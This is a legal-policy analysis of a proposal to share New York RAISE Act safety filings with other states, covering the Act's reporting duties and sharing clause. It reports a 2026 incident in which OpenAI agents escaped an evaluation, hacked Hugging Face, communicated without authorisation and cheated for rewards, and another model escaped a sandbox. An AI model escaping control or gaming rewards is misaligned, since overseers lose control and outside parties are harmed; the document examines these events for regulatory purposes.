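# Sharing New York's Frontier AI Safety Reports With Other States Through an Existing Financial-Regulatory Platform

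## The proposal and the New York law behind it

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, companies that build these models must publish some safety documents and file others in confidence with the state's financial regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS). California and Illinois have enacted similar laws, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) think tank, covers all three. A state without such a law receives no filings of its own, and its officials depend largely on what the companies make public.

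Keshav Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes narrowing that gap by having New York pass the confidential reports to other states through a system that financial regulators already have. It argues that no legislature would need to act first. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, published the article on 24 September. Narayan is a law student at Georgetown University with a master's degree in machine learning. The Institute for Law & AI's staff profile, *Keshav Narayan*, lists Narayan as a summer research fellow in US law and policy. The proposal is an outside researcher's idea and does not commit any agency to act.

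### The problem Narayan starts from

Narayan opens the article by pointing out that AI companies often use more advanced models internally than the ones they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so some of the most serious risks may arise before the public has access to a model. The article's example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, most of them instances of an unreleased research model, escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation onto the internet and coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

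When only the developer can use a model, the developer holds nearly all the evidence about it, and a government knows little more than what the developer tells it. Once a model is released, outside researchers can buy access and test it, and a state can hire them to assess it.

The proposal concerns the Act's confidential filings, because officials in other states can already read the public documents on companies' websites. There are two kinds of confidential filings: reports of critical safety incidents, which are certain serious events defined in the Act, and summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's in-house use of its own models, which only the largest developers must send.

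The article's standfirst describes the channel as an "existing financial-regulatory platform". This is probably the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), a licensing platform that state financial regulators share. That is inferred from the description, and the platform could instead be one of the systems that insurance regulators share, since DFS also regulates insurers.

By early December 2026, no public response to the proposal had come to light from DFS, other states' regulators or AI developers. This may mean little, because no developer has yet had to file a report under the Act, so nobody has had to decide whether to share one.

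### How New York arrived at its law

The RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, was tougher when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than in its final form. According to *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026), the bill barred developers from deploying a model in New York if it posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. The bill also required reports on a wider range of incidents and set higher fines than the final law.

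Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated with the sponsors to bring the text closer to SB 53, the frontier AI law that California had enacted in September 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature later pass a set of agreed changes. New York lawyers call this a chapter amendment. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, it cleared the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

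The final text copies California's in many places, including most of the legislative findings and many of the main definitions. Phillips-Robins and Singer suspect that Hochul wanted a framework less exposed to industry opposition. In a statement quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, Hochul presented the result as a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The borrowing helps Narayan's case because a California official reading a New York incident report would already know its terms, which have much the same legal meaning in both states. Officials in states with no frontier AI law would still have to learn them.

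The December agreement also created the office that will hold the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's promise, in the approval memorandum, of a new office "to receive these reports and help facilitate transparency and safety".

In November 2026, StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported on a second bill, which would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, require independent audits and potentially limit the computing resources that AI companies use. If New York lawmakers take up a bill this broad, avoiding legislation becomes less valuable, because they could add a clause on sharing with other states to it. Until then, Narayan's route is attractive because it works with the Act as it stands.

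### Which companies have to report

Two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue, determine who has obligations to New York and what those obligations are. Both appear in section 1420 of the state's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) sets out.

A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. "Foundation model" here means a model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general-purpose output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The large models behind general chatbots fit that description, but a program that only predicts protein shapes presumably does not. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations per second would need a little over three years to reach the threshold.

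The count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the model is a frontier model.

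Anyone outside government who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Once training has started, it is enough that the developer "intends to use" the necessary computing power. The developer does not have to release the model, because the definition does not use "deploy", the Act's term for making a model available to third parties. A company that trained a very large model and kept it entirely for its own staff would still qualify, which is the situation Narayan worries about. Businesses that only use, host or build on somebody else's model do not qualify, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

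Large frontier developers have heavier duties. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, which is 2026 for filings in 2027. Only large developers must register with the state and send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of danger. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model well past the computing threshold and sell almost nothing. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to give New York a summary of what its model might do when used in-house, so New York would have none to share with other states. The affiliate rule closes part of this gap by counting the whole corporate group's revenue when a small laboratory belongs to a rich group, but an independent laboratory with little revenue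 would still be exempt from the summary requirement.

The summaries concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition covers risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so it includes harm that starts inside the company.

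The Act's reach beyond New York's borders is less clear. Wiley says it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, while Davis Wright Tremaine says it targets developers who make their models available there. These descriptions could lead to different results for a company that sells one model in New York and runs a stronger one, for its own staff only, on servers in another state. The company might argue that the Act applies to each model separately and so does not cover the stronger one. Another reading is that selling any model in New York makes the company subject to the Act, which then covers everything it runs. This second reading better fits the purpose of the internal-use summaries, because otherwise a developer could avoid writing them by putting its computers in another state. But the Act is not yet in force, and no court has ruled on the question.

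### Why a financial regulator holds the reports

DFS regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms, so it seems at first an odd choice to oversee AI safety. The closest thing to an official explanation comes from its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow. According to GRC Report, she said the department already had experience balancing innovation with safeguards, particularly in finance, and presented the new office as an extension of that role. That experience might make DFS good at supervising companies, but it does not show that DFS knows much about AI. Phillips-Robins and Singer leave open whether New York or California has the capacity and understanding to enforce these laws.

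Some of the work resembles what financial regulators already do when they license lenders. Each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with its business names, its addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. It must renew the statement every two years or when ownership changes.

The Act refers only to "an office within the department of financial services", which reports to the superintendent and carries out the law. The state has since named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT opened its online portal for large frontier developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and those companies have until 1 January 2027 to register.

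The state's attorney general, Letitia James, is responsible for most of the enforcement. She can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and on 17 November she announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that the unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy. So even within New York, the office that receives the reports may have to pass them to the lawyers who would bring a case. That is probably one reason the Act includes a power to share them.

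For Narayan's proposal, DIGIT's location within DFS matters more than New York's reasons for putting it there. DFS already works with financial regulators in other states because lenders and money transmitters often do business in many states at once. New York's unusual choice of regulator therefore makes the shortcut possible. If the state had placed DIGIT in a technology or emergency-management department, the office would have had little obvious use for a platform for financial regulators. California gave its reports to existing state agencies and created no new office.

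### What "without new legislation" has to cover

Legislation means statutes, and agencies can act without a new one. The Act lets DIGIT write regulations, including rules that add to what developers must report or publish. An agency can also sign agreements with other agencies or with a platform's operator. Narayan's title would still be accurate if sharing needed a new DFS regulation and many such agreements, but not if it needed a new state statute. If New York could send the reports under current law but each receiving state had to change its own law first, New York would need no new legislation, but nationwide sharing still would.

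The claim therefore breaks down into four questions, and a weak answer to any one of them would limit the whole plan.

1. May New York send the reports? The Act offers real support here. DIGIT may pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities at its discretion, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* records. What needs checking is whether those entities include another state's agencies, since the one recipient that Wiley mentions by name is New York's own attorney general, and what conditions the Act puts on the discretion.

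2. Can the platform carry them? State regulators use NMLS to license financial firms, and an AI developer does not, merely by training a model, become one. A system can be secure and still have neither a place for a new kind of document nor permission to hold it.

3. Can another state receive them in confidence? New York exempts the reports from its own public records law. An agency in another state answers to that state's records law, under which a journalist or a competitor could ask for the same document.

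4. Can the receiving state do anything with them? Phillips-Robins and Singer observe that neither New York's law nor California's offers a framework for analysing incident reports or internal-use summaries once a government has them. A state with no frontier AI law has still less to go on. There is a further difficulty in using a financial platform, which is that the officials at the other end are likely to be financial regulators, with no evident authority over an AI company. To be of use, a report might have to move again, to an attorney general or an emergency-management agency, and its confidentiality would have to survive that second transfer as well.

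## What developers must report to New York

Another state can learn from a shared report only what the developer had to tell New York, so what the filings must contain limits what Narayan's plan could achieve. Developers send three filings to DIGIT, may send an urgent warning to another authority, and publish two other documents on their own websites.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who receives it |
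|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 72 hours | DIGIT |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | DIGIT |
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Before operating in New York, then at least every two years | DIGIT |
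| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed at least yearly | The public |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model | The public |

### What officials can already read

A frontier AI framework is a large developer's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include the thresholds for deciding that a model's abilities could be dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine a model's output) and the management of risk from internal use. The developer must follow its framework and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

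A transparency report describes a single model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Neither document requires a confidential channel, but both leave gaps. A developer must publish a transparency report only once it deploys a model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use. Giving an outside firm access mainly to test the model also doesn't count as deployment.

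Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the redacted text for five years, but the Act does not require them to send it to DIGIT, so New York would have no unredacted version to share. DIGIT may consider a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks, and such a rule could perhaps cover the redacted passages too.

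### What goes into an incident report

Section 1422 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), requires DIGIT to set up a way of reporting critical safety incidents. A report has four required fields:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

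A developer could probably meet this requirement in half a page. No field specifically requires the model's name, the cause of the incident, the number of people it harmed or what the developer has done since. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but does not have to. The Act also has no rules on how DIGIT should investigate or what evidence the developer should preserve. DIGIT could fill some of these gaps, because its rulemaking power covers information from after an incident.

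The developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger stops a company from putting off the deadline by never finishing its investigation. If engineers find convincing evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if the company's lawyers are still debating what happened. California allows 15 days, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

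When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The authority does not have to be DIGIT or, as the rule is worded, even a New York agency. Another state's police might therefore hear from the developer before DIGIT has anything to share.

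The public can also report incidents. DIGIT must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

### What counts as an incident

The definition of a critical safety incident depends partly on the definition of catastrophic risk, both of which appear in the New York State Senate's text of section 1420. Besides passing the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

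- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law then excludes three sources of risk. The first is a model's output, if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property includes intangible property, which may well cover data, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count toward the property damage threshold.

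A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not cover behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

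The categories for model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be reportable.

The materialised-risk category requires harm, but the Act is less clear about how much. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm passes the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. On a looser reading, a smaller harm would be enough if it came from a danger that could have become catastrophic. Only the deception category requires no harm, so it is the most likely to give officials warning before a disaster.

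### Would New York have heard about the Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. The incident can serve as a test of these four categories.

New York's Act was not yet in force. If it had been, and had covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, the incident would not have fit two of the four categories. The tests for model weights and loss of control both require a death or injury, and none has come to light. The incident therefore fails the first test whatever access the agents had, and the second even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents in the ordinary sense.

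The incident comes closer to fitting the materialised-risk category. The agents carried out a cyberattack that, on OpenAI's account, no human directed, and they evaded their developer's control, which are two of the listed kinds of conduct. But the harm appears to fall far short of $1 billion in damage. OpenAI reported that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. New York could therefore demand a report only on the looser reading.

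The remaining category is deception. The agents subverted OpenAI's controls, and the company would struggle to deny that this showed increased risk, because it called the incident a "warning shot". The exception for evaluations probably would not apply, because the evaluation tested whether models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive their developer, and because OpenAI also found related behaviour in earlier training runs.

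Getting around a control is not necessarily deceptive, and the Act does not define "deceptive techniques". OpenAI's analysis lists four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating at tasks to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and adopting goals from one another. It does not list deceiving OpenAI. A regulator could argue that agents deceive their developer when they communicate through a channel it does not know about, but the developer could reply that the agents never misled anyone.

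So OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report, although one could argue that the deception category applied. California's law has the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the state said the incident did not meet that law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That conclusion does not bind New York, but a developer's lawyers would cite it.

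The European Union's AI Act may reach further. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under that law but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI was also dissatisfied with California's threshold, and after the incident it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that broadly supports California's approach, says the state will need to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

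Narayan's own example might therefore never have been reported to DIGIT, and a better channel to other states would not help if New York had no report to send.

Even if the incident had been reportable, the parties could have argued about the deadline. OpenAI connected the suspicious activity on its own systems to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. Counting from 20 July, a report to New York would have been due on 23 July and one to California on 4 August. But in late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen an agent gain internet access without permission. The leaders who handled the security response in early July did not grasp the wider significance of what the agents were doing. The Act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. If one team's observations started the reporting period, a company could miss the deadline before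 its managers knew there was anything to report.

### What an internal-use summary may leave out

The internal-use summary might seem to solve this problem because it does not depend on a critical safety incident. It is also the only regular filing specifically about models that nobody outside the company can use.

Events in 2026 show why such a filing is useful. OpenAI said that in May and June it began training several research models it did not intend to release, and that the July evaluations ran with fewer safeguards than its public systems have. The day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, the company described a separate incident in which it paused a pre-release model. That model had escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*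 (2026). In both cases the public learned about an unreleased model because of something it had done outside the company, and a dangerous model that stayed inside would have attracted less attention.

A large frontier developer must send DIGIT a "summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes in writing, if DIGIT agrees. DIGIT must provide a confidential way to submit the summaries and take all reasonable precautions to restrict access to authorised personnel. It would have to reconcile that restriction with sending the summaries to other states.

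The word "any" gives developers some freedom, because this part of the Act requires them to summarise assessments but does not specify when they must do one. The framework fills part of this gap, since it must explain how the developer assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must then follow its framework.

But the developer writes the framework, and might promise an internal-use assessment only when a model passes a certain level of ability. If no model did so for six months, the company might have nothing to summarise for two quarters. The Act does not settle whether the company would then have to file a statement that no assessment took place.

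The contents are even less certain, because the Act does not specify what a summary must include. A developer might condense a 60-page assessment into two paragraphs that describe the general method and conclude that the risk is low. It could leave out which models it assessed, which safeguards it had switched off, how the tests went and whether its own staff disagreed with the conclusion. An official in another state could not then check that conclusion. The summary could also omit smaller dangers, since it concerns only risks that could exceed the thresholds for catastrophe.

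The Act limits how selective a developer can be. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and leaving out an important result could make a summary misleading. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception seems fair to developers who make honest mistakes, but it would make a case over a vague summary harder to win.

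The Hugging Face incident might not have appeared in one of these summaries. The first problem is that the Act does not define "internal use", and the term may not cover testing a model. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" as separate activities, so OpenAI could argue that evaluating a research model is part of developing it and falls outside the summary.

New York could reasonably point out that the agents were running on the company's own systems, and that frameworks must treat a model's evasion of oversight as a risk of internal use. Excluding models under test would make little sense, since they may be the ones the company understands least. Including them is probably the better reading, but DIGIT should put it in a regulation before a developer relies on the other one.

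The second problem is timing. If OpenAI had filed at the end of each calendar quarter, it would have submitted the June summary before the attack on Hugging Face. That summary probably would not have mentioned the earlier warning signs, since the company had not yet understood them. The next summary would have been due on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's public disclosure and five weeks after it published a full technical report. Other states would have learned more, and sooner, from OpenAI's website. The summary would be more useful for a company that preferred not to disclose incidents publicly, but such a company would also have the most reason to write one with little detail.

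### Registration and the RAISE Portal

The disclosure statement is meant to tell New York who the large developers are and whom to contact, and it contains little about safety. Section 1428, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. A privately held company must name all current owners of 5 per cent or more, and any from the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement need only list owners of 50 per cent or more. Large developers must file again if the information changes materially, and they also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

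Each developer must name three contacts, and the main one is responsible for receiving inquiries from DIGIT "or other governmental entities". This could help another state that received a four-line incident report and wanted to know more. But the Act does not specifically require the contact to answer another state's questions. DIGIT may not include the contacts' details in its published list of registered developers, so the other state might have to ask DIGIT for them first.

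DIGIT opened its online registration portal, the RAISE Portal, in November. The portal is behind a login, and the state's announcement did not name any company that the law covers, as Bot Mutiny noted. Once DIGIT publishes its list of companies, officials elsewhere will at least know which ones should be sending New York internal-use summaries.

DIGIT has had little time to prepare for these filings, since Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

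### Penalties for not filing

DIGIT can itself penalise failures to register. After notice and a hearing, it may fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in one, plus an amount equal to any unpaid assessments. A developer that went a full year without a statement would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of even the smallest company required to register.

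The attorney general has to bring a civil case to penalize a developer for missing incident reports and summaries. Morrison Foerster notes that the maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million are a tenth of what the legislature originally approved. The same maximums apply to false statements and to a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the Act provides no penalty if they don't. The attorney general might be able to use another law, since the Act leaves existing remedies in place. Otherwise, New York would be relying on the goodwill of smaller developers, which are also exempt from the internal-use summaries.

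The attorney general's new enforcement team is the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit, which will also provide technical expertise to other investigations, according to StateScoop. The unit was still hiring in mid-November, EconoTimes reported.

New York's hardest task may be discovering that a developer has failed to report an incident. An incident inside a company may harm no one outside it, and the people most likely to know about it work there. In September the attorney general's office urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through its whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). But the RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower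 protections that California included in SB 53, so employees who come forward would have to rely on other laws for protection against retaliation.

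## New York's authority to pass reports to other governments

Subdivision 5 of section 1422 gives DIGIT its power to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governments. The subdivision neither mentions nor excludes other states, so Narayan's plan depends on how DIGIT, and perhaps eventually a court, interprets a phrase that the Act does not define.

### What the sharing clause permits

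In the New York State Senate's text, the clause begins by stating that the office "may transmit" incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". DIGIT never has to share a report, and another state has no right to demand one. The permission covers only those two kinds of document and does not mention disclosure statements or DIGIT staff's analysis of filings. It probably covers incident reports from members of the public, because the Act has one reporting mechanism for the public and developers.

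The clause allows transmission "at their discretion". Davis Wright Tremaine takes this discretion to belong to DFS, as does Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Because the rest of the section treats the office as singular, "their" could literally refer to the receiving governments. That reading makes little sense, since only someone who already had the report could weigh the factors that follow.

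The clause lists five things to consider:

- the severity of the incident
- potential ongoing risks
- legal or regulatory obligations
- the need to coordinate with other governmental agencies or other entities
- the availability of information

The last of these is unclear, but it may refer to whether the recipient could get the same information elsewhere. The list is open-ended ("for example and without limitation"), so DIGIT can add other considerations, such as whether the receiving agency can store a document securely.

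Most of the reasons for withholding a report appear in a separate paragraph, under which DIGIT "may consider, at its discretion" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. Because DIGIT doesn't have to consider these risks, a developer could not easily argue that DIGIT broke the clause by giving a trade secret too little weight. The developer might still argue that sending the report was arbitrary, which is a general ground for challenging an agency's decision in New York.

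The clause names only one recipient, the state attorney general. DIGIT "shall consider" sending reports to that office but does not have to send them. The clause sets no conditions for any recipient. The other government does not have to promise confidentiality, and DIGIT does not have to tell the developer that it shared the report.

### Whether another state's agency is a "governmental entity"

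The New York State Senate's text of Section 1420 contains sixteen definitions, including "office", "department" and "person", but does not define "governmental entity". In ordinary English, the Ohio attorney general's office is plainly a governmental entity "other" than DIGIT.

The RAISE Act does not define "governmental entity," so no statutory definition displaces the term's common meaning. A definition did displace the common meaning of "agency" in *Matter of Town of Waterford v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation* (2012), decided by New York's highest court. The town had requested records about a project to dredge pollutants from the Hudson River. The state's environmental department withheld some papers it had exchanged with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), relying on an exemption for communications between agencies. Chief Judge Lippman wrote that the EPA would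 be an agency as people commonly understand the word. But the Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), the state's public records law, defines "agency" to mean state and municipal bodies, so the exemption did not apply.

A developer that wanted to keep its reports in New York could use FOIL differently, to argue that the RAISE Act's sharing clause covers only New York recipients. FOIL's definition of "agency", as published by the New York State Senate, ends with any "other governmental entity performing a governmental or proprietary function for the state" or its municipalities. The RAISE Act uses nearly the same phrase, which in FOIL refers only to New York bodies. The sharing clause also exempts any report sent to another governmental entity from disclosure under FOIL. FOIL does not govern Ohio's records, so the exemption would not protect a copy held in Ohio. Legislators who wrote the exemption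 for "any report transmitted" may have had recipients inside New York in mind.

This is probably the best argument against Narayan's reading, but FOIL confines governmental entities to New York only by adding the words "for the state", which the RAISE Act omits. The state's privacy law, as published by the New York State Senate, shows the same pattern in two neighbouring definitions. It defines an "agency" as a governmental entity acting for New York, and a "governmental unit" as one acting for the federal government, "any state" or a municipality. In both, any geographical limit on "governmental entity" comes from the words that follow it.

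If only New York bodies qualified, as the narrow reading holds, this clause would also not let DIGIT send the Federal Bureau of Investigation a report that a model had helped somebody make a biological weapon. Legislators who listed national security among the considerations are unlikely to have wanted that. And if "governmental entities" includes federal agencies, which FOIL does not cover either, the FOIL sentence gives little reason to exclude other states.

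The reference to coordinating with "other governmental agencies or other entities" supports Narayan's argument a little, because it has no geographical limit and incidents involving AI models will often cross state lines. But coordination is a reason for sending a report and does not define who may receive one. The words "or other entities" could include private companies, yet the clause gives DIGIT no power to send them reports.

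### How other New York laws describe sharing

A sceptic could also argue that the legislature may have left other states out of the RAISE Act deliberately, since it mentions them in other laws when it wants DFS to share with them. Section 110 of the Insurance Law, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Cooperation with other regulatory agencies* (2023), lets the superintendent share confidential material with "other local, state, federal, and international regulatory agencies". Section 36 of the Banking Law protects confidential bank examination material that DFS has shared with a regulator of "any other state", according to the New York State Senate's *Examinations; right of inspection; penalties for refusing to permit examination*.

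But another section of the Banking Law supports the broad reading. Section 599-q, reproduced in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Banking Law* (2026), lets DFS share mortgage loan originators' filings in the national mortgage registry with "all state and federal regulatory officials" who oversee the industry. The next subdivision lets the superintendent make sharing arrangements "for these purposes" with "other governmental agencies". That phrase has to include other states' agencies here, because otherwise the superintendent could not arrange the sharing that the previous subdivision allows.

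Section 599-q of New York's law uses almost the same words as the RAISE Act to cover other states. DFS also administers that section, which concerns the registry within NMLS, the platform Narayan probably has in mind. The comparison alone would not decide a case, because different legislators wrote these laws at different times. But section 599-q and the ordinary meaning of the words together make it likely that a court would accept another state's agency as a recipient.

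The same section lists the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of state regulators, and "other associations representing governmental agencies" separately from governmental agencies. That distinction could be a problem for the platform, because the RAISE Act permits transmission to governmental entities and does not mention associations. If DIGIT put a report on a system run by an association, a developer could object that DIGIT had given the report to a body outside government. DIGIT could answer that the association only hosts the file, much as a cloud storage company would. That answer would be more convincing if the association's staff could not open the file.

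DIGIT cannot rely on the financial laws in place of the RAISE Act, because none of them covers an AI developer's safety filing. The insurance power exists to help the superintendent perform duties under the Insurance Law, the bank examination provision concerns firms that DFS supervises and their affiliates, and section 599-q applies to mortgage loan originators.

Under the Insurance Law, a recipient of shared material must agree to keep it confidential, have the legal authority to do so, and verify that authority in writing. Sharing does not waive a legal privilege or claim of confidentiality, and the law expressly lets the superintendent sign agreements about how recipients use the information. The RAISE Act has none of these provisions, which makes it easier for DIGIT to send a report, particularly in an emergency, but gives developers less protection.

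DIGIT's lack of an express power to sign agreements probably matters less. DIGIT can refuse to send a report, so it can presumably also set terms for sending one. A developer might object that the legislature has elsewhere granted this power explicitly, but developers would have little reason to challenge a promise of confidentiality, since it protects them.

### Deciding on each report or sending everything

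The clause fits poorly with sending every filing to every participating state as soon as it arrives, although that would be the simplest way to share nationwide. Severity and ongoing risk differ from one report to the next, and if DIGIT had promised to send everything, a developer could argue that it had given up its discretion in advance.

DIGIT could more easily defend a standing policy of sharing incident reports than one of sharing internal-use summaries. The Act defines critical safety incidents so narrowly that DIGIT could reasonably consider all of them serious enough to share. Summaries will vary much more. Some might describe an urgent danger, while others might report low risk but disclose a good deal about an unreleased product.

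Section 1422(2)(b) also protects the summaries more strictly. It requires DIGIT to take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to reports related to internal use to "only personnel authorized to know the information". The Act does not specify who authorises them, or whether "personnel" means only DIGIT's own staff.

The restriction can hardly limit access to DIGIT's staff, because the sharing clause expressly lets the office send these summaries elsewhere, and that permission would be worthless if nobody outside DIGIT could read them. The two provisions are compatible if DIGIT may authorise particular people at the receiving agency. Letting any bank or mortgage examiner in 49 other states open a summary would be hard to reconcile with the restriction. Limiting access to named officials and recording each time one of them opens a file would fit much better.

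For summaries, DIGIT would be wise to get the written promise that the Insurance Law requires, even though the RAISE Act does not mention one. DIGIT has few other ways to protect a document once it leaves New York.

Some incident reports may need the same care. Each must state whether the incident was associated with internal use, and the restriction applies to "any reports related to internal use". The restriction comes directly after the rules on summaries, which suggests that the legislature had only summaries in mind. But the wording is broad enough to cover incident reports about unreleased models, the reports that matter most to Narayan's argument.

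DIGIT could keep its discretion without making a separate decision for every state. If ten large developers each filed a summary every quarter, DIGIT would make 40 decisions a year by deciding once whether to release each summary to every state that had signed an agreement. Deciding separately for each of the other 49 states would raise the total to 1,960. The difference matters because the governor announced the office's first full-time hire only in September, as Spangler reported.

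The clause does not appear to require a separate decision for each recipient. The need for coordination could still justify treating some states differently. If an AI agent had attacked a hospital network in Pennsylvania, officials there would have a stronger claim to receive the report quickly than officials in Oregon. DIGIT could send the report to Pennsylvania within the hour and decide about the other states the next day.

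### What DIGIT can do by regulation

Section 1429 authorises DIGIT to write rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). The sharing clause is one of those provisions, so DIGIT could write a regulation on who may receive reports, how recipients must protect them, and how quickly DIGIT will decide whether to send them.

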